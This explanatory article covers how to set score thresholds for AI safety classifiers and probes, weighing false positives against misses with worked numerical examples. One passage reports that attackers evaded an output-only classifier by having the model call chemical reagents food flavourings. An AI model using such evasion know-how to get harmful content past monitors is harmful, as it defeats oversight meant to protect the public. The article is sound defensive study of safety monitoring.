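# Choosing decision thresholds for noisy safety classifiers

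## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety filter is software that screens the traffic between people and an AI model for content the operator wants to keep out, such as instructions for making a weapon. It usually consists of a classifier and a rule. The classifier reads a piece of text and gives it a numerical score, with a higher score meaning the text is more likely to be harmful, or more seriously harmful. The rule turns the score into an action. The simplest rule has one threshold. The filter acts, for instance by refusing, if the score is at or above the threshold, and otherwise lets the text through. No classifier separates harmful text from harmless text perfectly, so choosing a threshold also means choosing how much harmful text gets through and how much harmless text is stopped.

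In the notation of *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), an output y has a score t(y), and the filter replaces y with a refusal whenever t(y) is at or above the threshold τ, or t(y) ≥ τ. The notation does not specify where t comes from or what its values mean, but both matter for choosing τ.

### Where the score comes from

An input classifier reads the user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two separate tasks for one model, because users mostly ask for help and the assistant mostly provides it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design at Anthropic, an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer in the context of the request. Attackers had got answers past an output-only classifier by telling the model to use innocent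 names for chemicals, such as calling reagents food flavourings, so that the answers looked harmless when read without the request.

The classifier is often a guard model, a language model that developers have trained or prompted to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. The model computes these numbers anyway while processing text, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe score above the threshold triggers a countermeasure. They also prompted ordinary Gemini models to judge the same requests. These models reply with a verdict instead of a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

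Getting a score out of a guard model takes an extra step, because a guard model produces words. At each step a language model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), and a larger logit means a more probable token. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, to begin every verdict with "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these is a single token, so the probability of the first token can serve as the score. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give the usual calculation, which ignores the rest of the vocabulary and compares just the two logits:

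p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, a lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 selects whichever word has the higher probability. It is an obvious default, and Ball and Haupt use it for Llama Guard, but it does not account for how bad either error would be.

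Small choices in this calculation change the score. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM guard models that answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a message is harmful. Because a vocabulary may hold several spellings of each word, the researchers take the 20 most probable first tokens, add up the probabilities of those that contain "yes", do the same for "no", and divide the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.30. The two-token formula gives 0.50/0.80, or 0.63, and the summed version gives 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. With the threshold at 0.65, the same message would trigger the filter only under the summed version.

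A guard score can also be based on the text rather than the verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents a model that estimates the text's log-probability under the label "unsafe" and subtracts its log-probability under the label "safe". A positive score means that the text is more probable under "unsafe", so the default threshold is zero. Reading off the verdict token is the special case in which the verdict is the only text compared.

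Deployed filters often have more than one score and more than one threshold. When a moderation service returns a score for each category of harm, Inan and colleagues use the highest as the overall score. *PGuard* (2026) instead keeps the categories separate. Its classifier scores the text after every token as the model writes, and its thresholds differ by category, between requests and answers, and between text-only and image-with-text inputs.

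Systems also differ in what they do when a score reaches the threshold. Anthropic's classifiers for its Opus 5 models run on every request, and higher-risk requests are either sent to a less capable model or blocked, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Other filters send the item to a human reviewer, or only log it. A flag is a score at or above the threshold, whatever action follows. Some evaluations use the word more narrowly. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, counts a message as flagged only if the service recommends that somebody act on it, not if the service merely records it. Flag rates based on the two definitions are not comparable.

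### Two error rates and the curve between them

The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the filter flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. Because each rate is calculated separately within the benign or harmful items, neither depends on how common harmful items are.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for benign exchanges and 3 for harmful ones. Real scores seldom follow such simple distributions, but this assumption makes every quantity easy to compute. The table gives the results for one day. Its last column is the precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

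| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Benign items flagged | Harmful items caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 158,600 | 98 | 0.06% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 66,800 | 93 | 0.14% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 22,700 | 84 | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 6,200 | 69 | 1.1% |
| 3.0 | 0.135% | 50.0% | 1,350 | 50 | 3.6% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 53.6% | 1,000 | 46 | 4.4% |
| 4.0 | 0.003% | 84.1% | 32 | 16 | 33% |

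As the threshold rises down the table, the false positive rate falls and the false negative rate rises. At a threshold of 3.0 instead of 2.0, the classifier flags about 21,400 fewer benign exchanges a day but misses 34 more harmful ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the exchanges contain, which the scores don't measure.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same trade-off by plotting the share of harmful items caught against the false positive rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Raising the threshold moves the filter down and to the left along the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the running example the area is 0.98, yet at a false positive rate of 0.1% the filter misses more than half of the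 harmful exchanges. The area averages over the whole curve, but an operator with a lot of benign traffic can use only the far left end, where the false positive rate is low.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that safety classifiers were more accurate overall when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, one fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of the harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Someone choosing by overall accuracy would have picked the worse filter for that false positive rate.

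Announcements about deployed filters tend not to distinguish moving along a curve from getting a better curve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for this model than in any earlier launch. That is a move along the curve, towards fewer misses and more false positives. Just over five weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model in the company's own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier on them. Part of the reduction comes from a decision to allow more, and part may come from better discrimination. The post says that the new classifier still generally triggers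 on harmful content but gives no before-and-after miss rates, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the reduction came from each.

### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Precision, unlike the two error rates, depends heavily on the base rate. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which is about detecting phishing websites, writes the relation out. If R is the share of harmful items caught, FPR the false positive rate and r the base rate, then

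precision = R·r / (R·r + FPR·(1 − r))

Suppose the service in our example used a much better filter, one that catches 95% of harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This would require the bell curves to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart instead of 3. The filter would flag 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so its precision would be 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%. Even with both error rates this low, more than nine in ten flags would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

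Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show how good a filter must be for at least half its flags to be right. His subject is the prediction of violent re-arrest among defendants awaiting trial, but the algebra applies to any rare outcome. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful items caught divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more likely the tool is to flag a harmful item than a benign one. It must be at least (1 − r)/r, where r is the base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 9,999 at one in 10,000. The better filter above reaches 950. With the bell curves of the running example, raising the threshold to about 4.25 brings the ratio to 9,999, but the filter then catches only about 11 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

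Precision depends on the likelihood ratio and the base rate, so raising either one improves it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against AI-driven scams, gives an example in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, ten times the base rate of the running example. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of benign interactions pass then has a precision of 47.4%. The paper also suggests raising the base rate by running the check only at points such as a large money transfer, where attacks make up more of the traffic.

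The problem is hard to see on test sets because a large share of their items are harmful. Padhi and colleagues evaluated their larger model on pooled public benchmarks in which about 40% of the items were harmful. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it caught 73.5% of the harmful items with a precision of 78.1%, which implies a false positive rate of about 14%. On the traffic in the running example, the same error rates would produce about 140,000 false flags a day and a precision of about 0.05%. Real use would produce fewer false flags, since some of the benchmarks contain benign items written to look harmful, which are easier to flag by mistake than ordinary conversation. Kramár and colleagues measured this difference directly. At the same threshold, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of benign questions about cybersecurity. A published false positive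 rate is therefore of little use without knowing what kind of benign items it was measured on.

When a test produces no false positives, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate, even though the true false positive rate may be above zero. *SITO* avoids this by computing precision from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, using the lowest plausible share caught and the highest plausible false positive rate, at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If 1,000 benign test items produce no false positives, the interval that *SITO* uses still includes false positive rates of up to nearly 0.4%, which in the running example would mean up to 3,800 false flags a day.

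Results from a deployed system are better than these benchmark numbers suggest, but still a concern. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter for a month on live traffic to a Claude model, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 per 1,000,000 exchanges. If only 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least four in five refusals would be mistakes, even if the filter missed nothing. The system's first stage, a probe, flags about 5.5% of traffic. This higher rate is acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, and the user doesn't notice.

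### Noise and calibration

Noise is variation in an item's score that does not reflect a difference in its harmfulness. It can come from the random starting values used in training, a change of wording that preserves the meaning, or a single odd token. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and found that results varied substantially between otherwise identical probes. Cunningham and colleagues worried that, because their probe scores text continuously, one token with a spuriously high score could cause a whole exchange to be flagged. They therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time in training and used a running average in deployment. Noise matters most for borderline items, whose average score is close enough to the threshold that noise can change the decision.

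Scores are calibrated if, read as probabilities, they match observed frequencies: of the items that score 0.8, 80% should be harmful. A score can rank items well without being calibrated. In the running example, an exchange that scores 3, the average for harmful exchanges, has less than a 1% chance of being harmful because benign exchanges are so much more numerous. The output of the token formula lies between 0 and 1, but it is not guaranteed to be a calibrated probability. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models on messages that contain no request. Llama Guard put the probability of "safe" at 75.5% for a single space and at 18.2% for the word "unsafe". Recalibration can correct such numbers by rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves, however, that a rescaling that keeps the items in the same order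 leaves the available pairs of error rates, and therefore the ROC curve, unchanged. It does give the operator a more accurate estimate of where on that curve a threshold lies.

### Probability of harm and severity of harm

The definition of a score at the start of this section combined two different quantities, the probability of harm and its severity. A request for swearwords to use on a neighbour almost certainly breaks a policy against profanity, but missing it would do little harm. A question about growing a virus is probably from a student, but in the rare case where it is not, the harm could be enormous. Anthropic used this distinction to justify its original biology filter, which blocked almost all biology queries. The company knew that many were legitimate, but argued that misuse could be catastrophic enough to justify blocking queries that were unlikely to be harmful.

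The token formula gives, at best, the probability that a text breaks the policy. Ding and colleagues wanted to measure severity instead, so they trained a model to give a score from 0 to 100, divided into five tiers from benign to extreme. They also tested whether existing guard models could separate content by severity if the threshold on p(unsafe) was adjusted. Even with a threshold tuned for each of three levels of strictness, Qwen3Guard did 19.2% worse on user prompts under the loosest policy than under the strictest, on a measure that combines precision with the share of harm caught. This is probably because a model trained on yes-or-no labels can be as certain about a mild violation as about a grave one, so raising the threshold stops it from flagging uncertain cases but not mild ones.

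Some scales are defined in a way that mixes severity with the probability of a violation. The severity rubric in *BingoGuard* (2025) rates a response as more severe if it leaves no room for an innocent reading, and its example of an ambiguous case is a text about "coke" that could mean cocaine or the soft drink. But that ambiguity affects the probability that the text is about a drug at all. On such a scale, a middling score can mean either a certain but minor violation or a doubtful but serious one, and a single threshold has to treat them alike.

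There are four main ways to set the threshold. One is to calculate it from how bad a missed harmful item is compared with a false alarm. Another is to cap one error rate, such as flagging at most 0.1% of benign requests, and accept the resulting miss rate. A policy team may prefer to write down how severe an item must be before the filter acts, and then choose a threshold that matches that description. The designer can also set two thresholds and give items that score between them a further check or a milder response. The choice depends on four questions of fact: whether the scores can be treated as probabilities, how large the noise is around the threshold, how much the wording of the policy and the prompt shifts the scores, and whether error rates measured on a test set hold on future traffic. If the scores can't be treated as probabilities, the calculation in the first method has little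 basis.

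## Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

In decision theory, the operator calculates the threshold from the loss caused by a miss relative to the loss caused by a false positive. The classifier supplies the probability that an item is harmful, and the operator chooses the action with the lower expected loss for that item. The operator does not choose the two error rates directly, because they follow from the relative losses.

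### The rule and its derivation

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the item does damage only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)·C_FP. Letting it through does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p·C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

p·C_FN ≥ (1 − p)·C_FP

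and solving for p gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a slightly more general version that allows correct decisions to have costs too. C_FP is then the cost of flagging a benign item minus the cost of letting it through, and C_FN is the cost of missing a harmful item minus the cost of catching it. If half of the people a filter refuses get the same material elsewhere, a catch prevents only half the harm, so C_FN is half the damage that a miss does.

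The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, which is also the default in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, warns that this default is wrong for most uses. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that judging a classifier by its accuracy also assumes the two errors are equally bad. They found that accuracy was still the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

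If the probabilities and costs are correct, no other way of using the same scores has a lower expected total cost than this rule. The rule also works when costs differ from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate card payment it approves and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. It loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate payment and gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, but a $1,000 payment at about 4%. A filter that covers both profanity and weapons can account for severity in the same way, by using a larger C_FN, and so a lower threshold, for weapons.

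### Bringing in the base rate

The probability p depends on how common harmful items are. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is harmful equal the odds given by the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio L(s), which is how many times more common the score s is among harmful items than among benign ones. (Pollanen's likelihood ratio compared all flagged items, whereas this one is for a single score.) With base rate r, the rule becomes: flag when

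L(s) ≥ (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − r) / r

So costs alone do not determine a threshold on the score. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) similarly argue that scientists who use the social cost of an error to decide how much evidence to require need base rates as well as values.

Suppose that in the running example a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives. The probability threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and L(s) must be at least 9,999/1,000, or about 10. For the two bell curves, L(s) = exp(3s − 4.5), which reaches 10 at a score of about 2.27. With the threshold at that score, the false positive rate is about 1.2% and the miss rate about 23%, so in one day the filter flags about 11,700 benign exchanges and catches 77 of the 100 harmful ones. Together, the day's errors are as bad as about 34,900 false positives, compared with 38,600 at a threshold of 2.0 and 37,100 at 2.5.

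The cost changes slowly near the best threshold, which supports using the rule even when the cost ratio is uncertain. An operator who misjudges the ratio by a factor of two in either direction incurs a cost only 6–8% above the minimum.

Ignoring the base rate is a far worse mistake. Developers often train classifiers on data with a much higher proportion of harmful items than real traffic. Suppose half the training items are harmful and the scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. An item with a likelihood ratio of 10 then scores 0.91, although its probability of being harmful in live traffic is 0.1%. A threshold of 0.1% in live traffic therefore corresponds to a score of 0.91. Applying 0.1% directly to the scores would flag about 789,000 benign exchanges a day. Elkan proves a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. It assumes that only the mixture has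 changed, so harmful and benign items each look the same as before.

### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of this method to set the threshold for their cyberattack probes, but they weighted error rates instead of assigning costs to individual errors. They tried thresholds on a validation set (labelled data kept apart from the training data) and chose the one with the lowest weighted average error. The weights were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false positive rate on hard benign cases, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The scores do not need to be calibrated probabilities, because the method counts errors on labelled examples.

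The weights seem to make a false positive ten times as bad as a miss. But one percentage point on the false positive rate is about 10,000 exchanges a day in the running example, and one percentage point on the miss rate is a single exchange. The expected cost per exchange is C_FP·(1 − r)·FPR + C_FN·r·FNR, where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the miss rate. Matching its terms to 50·FPR + 5·FNR gives

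C_FN / C_FP = (5 / 50) × (1 − r) / r

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one miss therefore counts as about 1,000 false positives, the ratio used above. At 1 in 1,000 it counts as about 100, and at 1 in 100,000 as about 10,000. The weights alone don't determine how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, because that also depends on the base rate. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly on the grounds that "true negatives are very rare", by which they presumably mean that real attacks are rare.

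The weight of 2 on hard benign cases does not affect the threshold, because the validation data contain only ordinary prompts and short attack prompts. It affects only the test score that the researchers use to compare classifiers, and it may not have the effect they intended. They chose a low weight because they consider an occasional false positive on hard benign cases acceptable. But if these cases make up 1% of benign traffic, a weight of 2 on their error rate makes each false positive on them count about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt. The two would count equally if hard cases made up about 4%.

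An appendix reports results under an earlier weighting, which put a weight of 1 on misses instead of 5. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the earlier weighting makes one miss count as much as about 200 false positives. The table gives the results for the probe the researchers selected.

| Error rate of the selected probe | Weight 5 on misses | Weight 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
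| False positives, short hard benign cases | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses, attacks that another model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The researchers also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs, so the two columns may differ in the probe as well as the threshold.

The weighting also changed which classifier had the lower weighted test error. With a weight of 5, the error was 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe. With a weight of 1, it was 1.32% for Flash and 0.88% for the probe. Flash has no threshold to adjust, so its weighted error changed only because the weight did.

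Kramár and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 5 because they found the miss rates at 1 extremely high. They were judging the error rates that a weight produced, not estimating the harm of an attack. This is a reasonable way for a team to learn what it is willing to accept, but it means that its judgement of tolerable error rates helped set the costs, when in theory the costs should determine the error rates.

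### Disputed costs and very large ones

The most common objection is that nobody knows how much harm each error does. There is no market price for refusing a student's legitimate question, or for letting through part of a weapon recipe. False positives and misses mostly harm different people, so asking users what they would prefer does not settle the question either. The table shows how much the threshold depends on the estimated harms in the running example.

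| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Probability threshold | Score threshold | Benign items flagged per day | Harmful items caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.57 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.04 | 1,200 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.27 | 11,700 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.50 | 66,800 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.73 | 232,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | −0.04 | 514,000 | 99.9 |

Each tenfold increase in the cost of a miss relative to a false positive lowers the score threshold by about 0.77. If a miss is a million times as costly as a false positive, the filter flags more than half of all traffic. Raising the ratio from 100,000 to a million adds 282,000 false positives a day to catch about one more harmful exchange. Anyone who thinks a miss could contribute to a catastrophe can easily arrive at ratios this high. Anthropic's original biology filter, which blocked almost all biology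 queries, was based on this kind of reasoning.

Part of the answer is that C_FN is the cost of an average miss, not the worst one. Suppose one missed exchange in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is as bad as 10 billion false positives. The ratio of C_FN to C_FP is then 1,000. This stops the threshold from collapsing, but the 1 in 10 million is a guess. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 100,000, and the filter should flag almost a quarter of benign traffic.

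The rule also assumes, as Flores and colleagues state explicitly, that the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual errors. This is implausible at the extremes. A service that refuses half of all requests loses its users, so the cost per false positive rises with the number of false positives. Attackers can also try again after a refusal, so a classifier that stops three-quarters of attempts may stop a smaller share of attackers. An operator could include both effects in the costs, but the simple formula would no longer give the threshold.

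Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false positive, even if the operator never states one. In the running example, an operator who caps false positives at 0.1% sets the threshold at 3.09, which is the best threshold only if a miss is as bad as about 85 false positives. Someone who thinks a miss is far worse than that has a reason to object to the cap that would have been hard to see from the error rates alone.

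### Computing the choice over a range of costs

Medical researchers have the same difficulty, since doctors and patients disagree about how much unnecessary treatment is worth accepting to find one more case of disease. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed evaluating a prediction model over a range of thresholds instead of at one. They start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, since that reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. If this threshold probability is t, a false positive is worth t/(1 − t) of a true positive. The net benefit of a model, tested on N people, is then

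net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

A decision curve plots net benefit against t. It usually also shows the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody, because a model can do worse than either.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an example with 100 men, 25 of whom have an aggressive prostate cancer. Selecting men with a new blood marker would lead to 72 biopsies and find 22 of the cancers. A doctor willing to do up to 10 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, which means that the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. At that threshold, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9, or 16.7 per 100 men, and using the marker has a net benefit of 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. At a threshold of 20%, the marker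 has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3. Biopsying everyone is better below a threshold of about 11%, and using the marker is better above it, so doctors who weigh the two errors differently should still make the same choice if their thresholds are on the same side of 11%.

The same paper uses a urologist's reasoning to find a reasonable range of thresholds. He wouldn't biopsy below a risk of 5%, partly because biopsies cause infection in about 4% of men, and he can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy above 20%. The equivalent question for a filter is how many people the operator would accept wrongly refusing in order to stop one harmful exchange. The operator has to answer for exchanges right at the threshold. In the running example with a ratio of 1,000, the filter makes about 150 false positives per catch overall, but 1,000 per catch among exchanges that score right at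 the threshold of 2.27. An operator who gives the overall figure will set the threshold too high.

At the same ratio, the filter's net benefit is 77 − 11.7 ≈ 65, equivalent to catching 65 harmful exchanges a day with no false positives. Flagging everything would score about −900. At a ratio of a million, the filter scores 99.4 and flagging everything scores 99.0, so the classifier adds very little.

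The method helps most when the disagreement is modest. The urologist's range of 5–20% corresponds to between 19 and 4 unnecessary biopsies per cancer, a factor of about five. People who disagree about catastrophic misuse might consider a miss as bad as anywhere from 100 to 100,000 false positives, which in the running example means flagging anywhere from 1,200 to 232,000 benign exchanges a day. A decision curve can still show that one filter beats another across that range, or that the ranking reverses within it, as it did for the Gemini classifiers, but it can't determine where in that range to set the threshold.

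Averaging net benefit over the range needs care. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that net benefits at different thresholds are not generally comparable, because the value of a false positive changes with t. Flores and colleagues offer a measure that averages the expected cost of errors over only the cost ratios the evaluator considers plausible. It helps an operator who must pick a classifier before settling the costs, but the operator still has to choose the range and how to weight each part of it.

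### The action sets the cost of a false positive

The operator can resolve some of the disagreement about C_FP by specifying what a flag does. Millard and colleagues contrast statins, whose harms are small enough to justify a low threshold, with major cancer surgery, which calls for a high one. A refusal denies a benign user the answer, whereas an automatic second check uses a little computation and perhaps causes a short delay. If the check is a hundredth as bad as a refusal, and a miss is as bad as before, the ratio in the running example rises from 1,000 to 100,000 and the threshold falls from 2.27 to 0.73.

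However, the cost of a miss may also depend on the action. Logging an exchange barely affects a benign user, but it doesn't stop a harmful answer from reaching anyone. By Elkan's definition, C_FN for logging is only the value of having the record, so a low false-positive cost does not automatically justify a low threshold.

A wrong automatic decision can harm different groups of people, depending on how the classifier is used. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2023) describes two uses in content moderation. When users have reported a post, the classifier removes it automatically if the score is high enough and otherwise passes it to a human moderator, so an error takes down harmless content. For new posts, the classifier lets those it judges clearly harmless skip human review, so an error exposes users to harmful content.

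Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, note that a diagnostician who chooses among several actions according to how probable the disease is can set two or three thresholds at once. An operator who can log, check or refuse is in the same position, and needs to estimate the costs of both kinds of error separately for each action.

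## Setting the threshold to keep one error rate under a limit

People who disagree about how bad a miss is may still agree on a limit for how often a filter refuses harmless requests. An operator can then set the threshold to catch as much harm as possible while staying under that limit. This doesn't require estimating how bad each kind of error is or how common harmful requests are. The scores have to rank items well, but they don't have to behave like probabilities. The operator does need enough examples of the kind of item the limit applies to, which here is harmless requests.

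### The Neyman-Pearson rule

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson rule, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for testing hypotheses. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) dates the theoretical study of classifiers built this way to 2002. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, define the goal as the classifier with the lowest rate of one error among all those that keep the other at or below a limit α. If the cap is on false positives, the rule is to

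minimise the miss rate, subject to false positive rate ≤ α

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best solution flags items in order of likelihood ratio, from highest to lowest, until the false positive rate reaches α. In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below α. The cost rule ranks items the same way and differs only in how far down the ranking it goes.

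Operators usually cap false refusals, because customers complain about them. A safety regulator might cap misses instead. The mathematics is the same with the labels swapped, and Tong and colleagues are mostly concerned with misses, such as cancers that a test fails to detect and mass killings that a forecast fails to predict. The table applies one cap of each kind to the running example. The last column gives the number of false positives that one miss would have to count as for the cost rule to choose the same threshold.

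| Cap | Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Benign items flagged per day | Harmful items caught per day | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at most 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 1,000 | 46 | 85 |
| Misses at most 5% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 5% | 87,700 | 95 | 15,000 |

The second cap puts about 180 times as much weight on a miss as the first, though both sound strict. No threshold for this classifier satisfies both.

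### Why the obvious threshold breaks the cap half the time

A threshold that keeps the measured false positive rate within the cap on a sample of benign items can still exceed the cap on the true distribution of benign scores, which nobody knows in practice. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold at which the measured false positive rate was within a 5% cap. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which measures the error on several parts of the data in turn and averages the results, did no better.

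The reason is sampling luck. If the sample happens to contain few high-scoring benign items, the threshold comes out too low, and if it contains many, the threshold comes out too high. Aiming exactly at the cap means landing on the wrong side of it about as often as not. The correction is to aim below the cap, by a margin that depends on the size of the sample. Tong and colleagues calculate the margin from order statistics, which are the scores sorted by size:

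1. Set aside n benign examples that played no part in training the classifier, and score them.
2. Choose the cap α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance that the true false positive rate exceeds the cap.
3. For each m from 0 upwards, calculate the chance of breaking the cap if m of the n examples score above the threshold. That chance is at most the sum, over i from 0 to m, of C(n, i)·αⁱ·(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.
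4. Take the largest m for which this sum is no more than δ.
5. Put the threshold just above the (m + 1)-th highest score, so that only m examples exceed it.

The sum in step 3 is a binomial probability. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly a share α of all benign items exceed. The chosen threshold falls below the ideal one only if at most m of the n examples score above the ideal one. Each example exceeds the ideal threshold with probability α, whatever the score distribution, so the bound holds for any classifier.

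With the 0.1% cap and 10,000 benign examples, the obvious method lets 10 of them exceed the threshold and has a 58% chance of breaking the cap. With δ at 5%, the corrected method allows only 4. This typically raises the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.31 and the miss rate from 54% to about 62%. More data makes this margin smaller, as the next table shows for the same cap and tolerance.

| Benign examples | Examples allowed above the threshold | Typical threshold | Typical miss rate |
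|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 3.50 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3.31 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 3.14 | 56% |
| Unlimited | – | 3.09 | 54% |

### How many examples a cap requires

The strictest choice in step 4 is m = 0, which puts the threshold just above the highest benign score in the sample. The chance of exceeding the cap is then (1 − α)ⁿ. If that is above δ, the sample is too small to guarantee the cap at the chosen confidence, so n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). For 95% confidence, a 0.1% cap on false positives needs at least 2,995 benign examples, and a 5% cap on misses needs at least 59 harmful ones.

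The 59 harmful examples are much harder to collect than the benign ones. Random traffic in the running example is 99.99% benign, so it can serve as the benign sample without labelling, and an occasional harmful item in it pushes the threshold up only slightly. To find 59 harmful exchanges in the same traffic, reviewers would have to read about 590,000. A regulator would probably have to use attacks written for the purpose, and the guarantee would then cover only attacks of that kind. A sample of 59 also requires a wide margin. The threshold goes just below the lowest harmful score, typically at about 0.73, and the filter flags 23% of benign traffic instead of 8.8%. With 1,000 harmful examples, it flags about 11%.

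The mass-killing forecasts have the same problem. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 preceded the start of a mass killing. Tong and colleagues trained their classifiers on half of those 60 and used the other 30 to set the threshold. At the 90% confidence they used, 30 examples are too few to support a miss-rate limit below about 7.4%.

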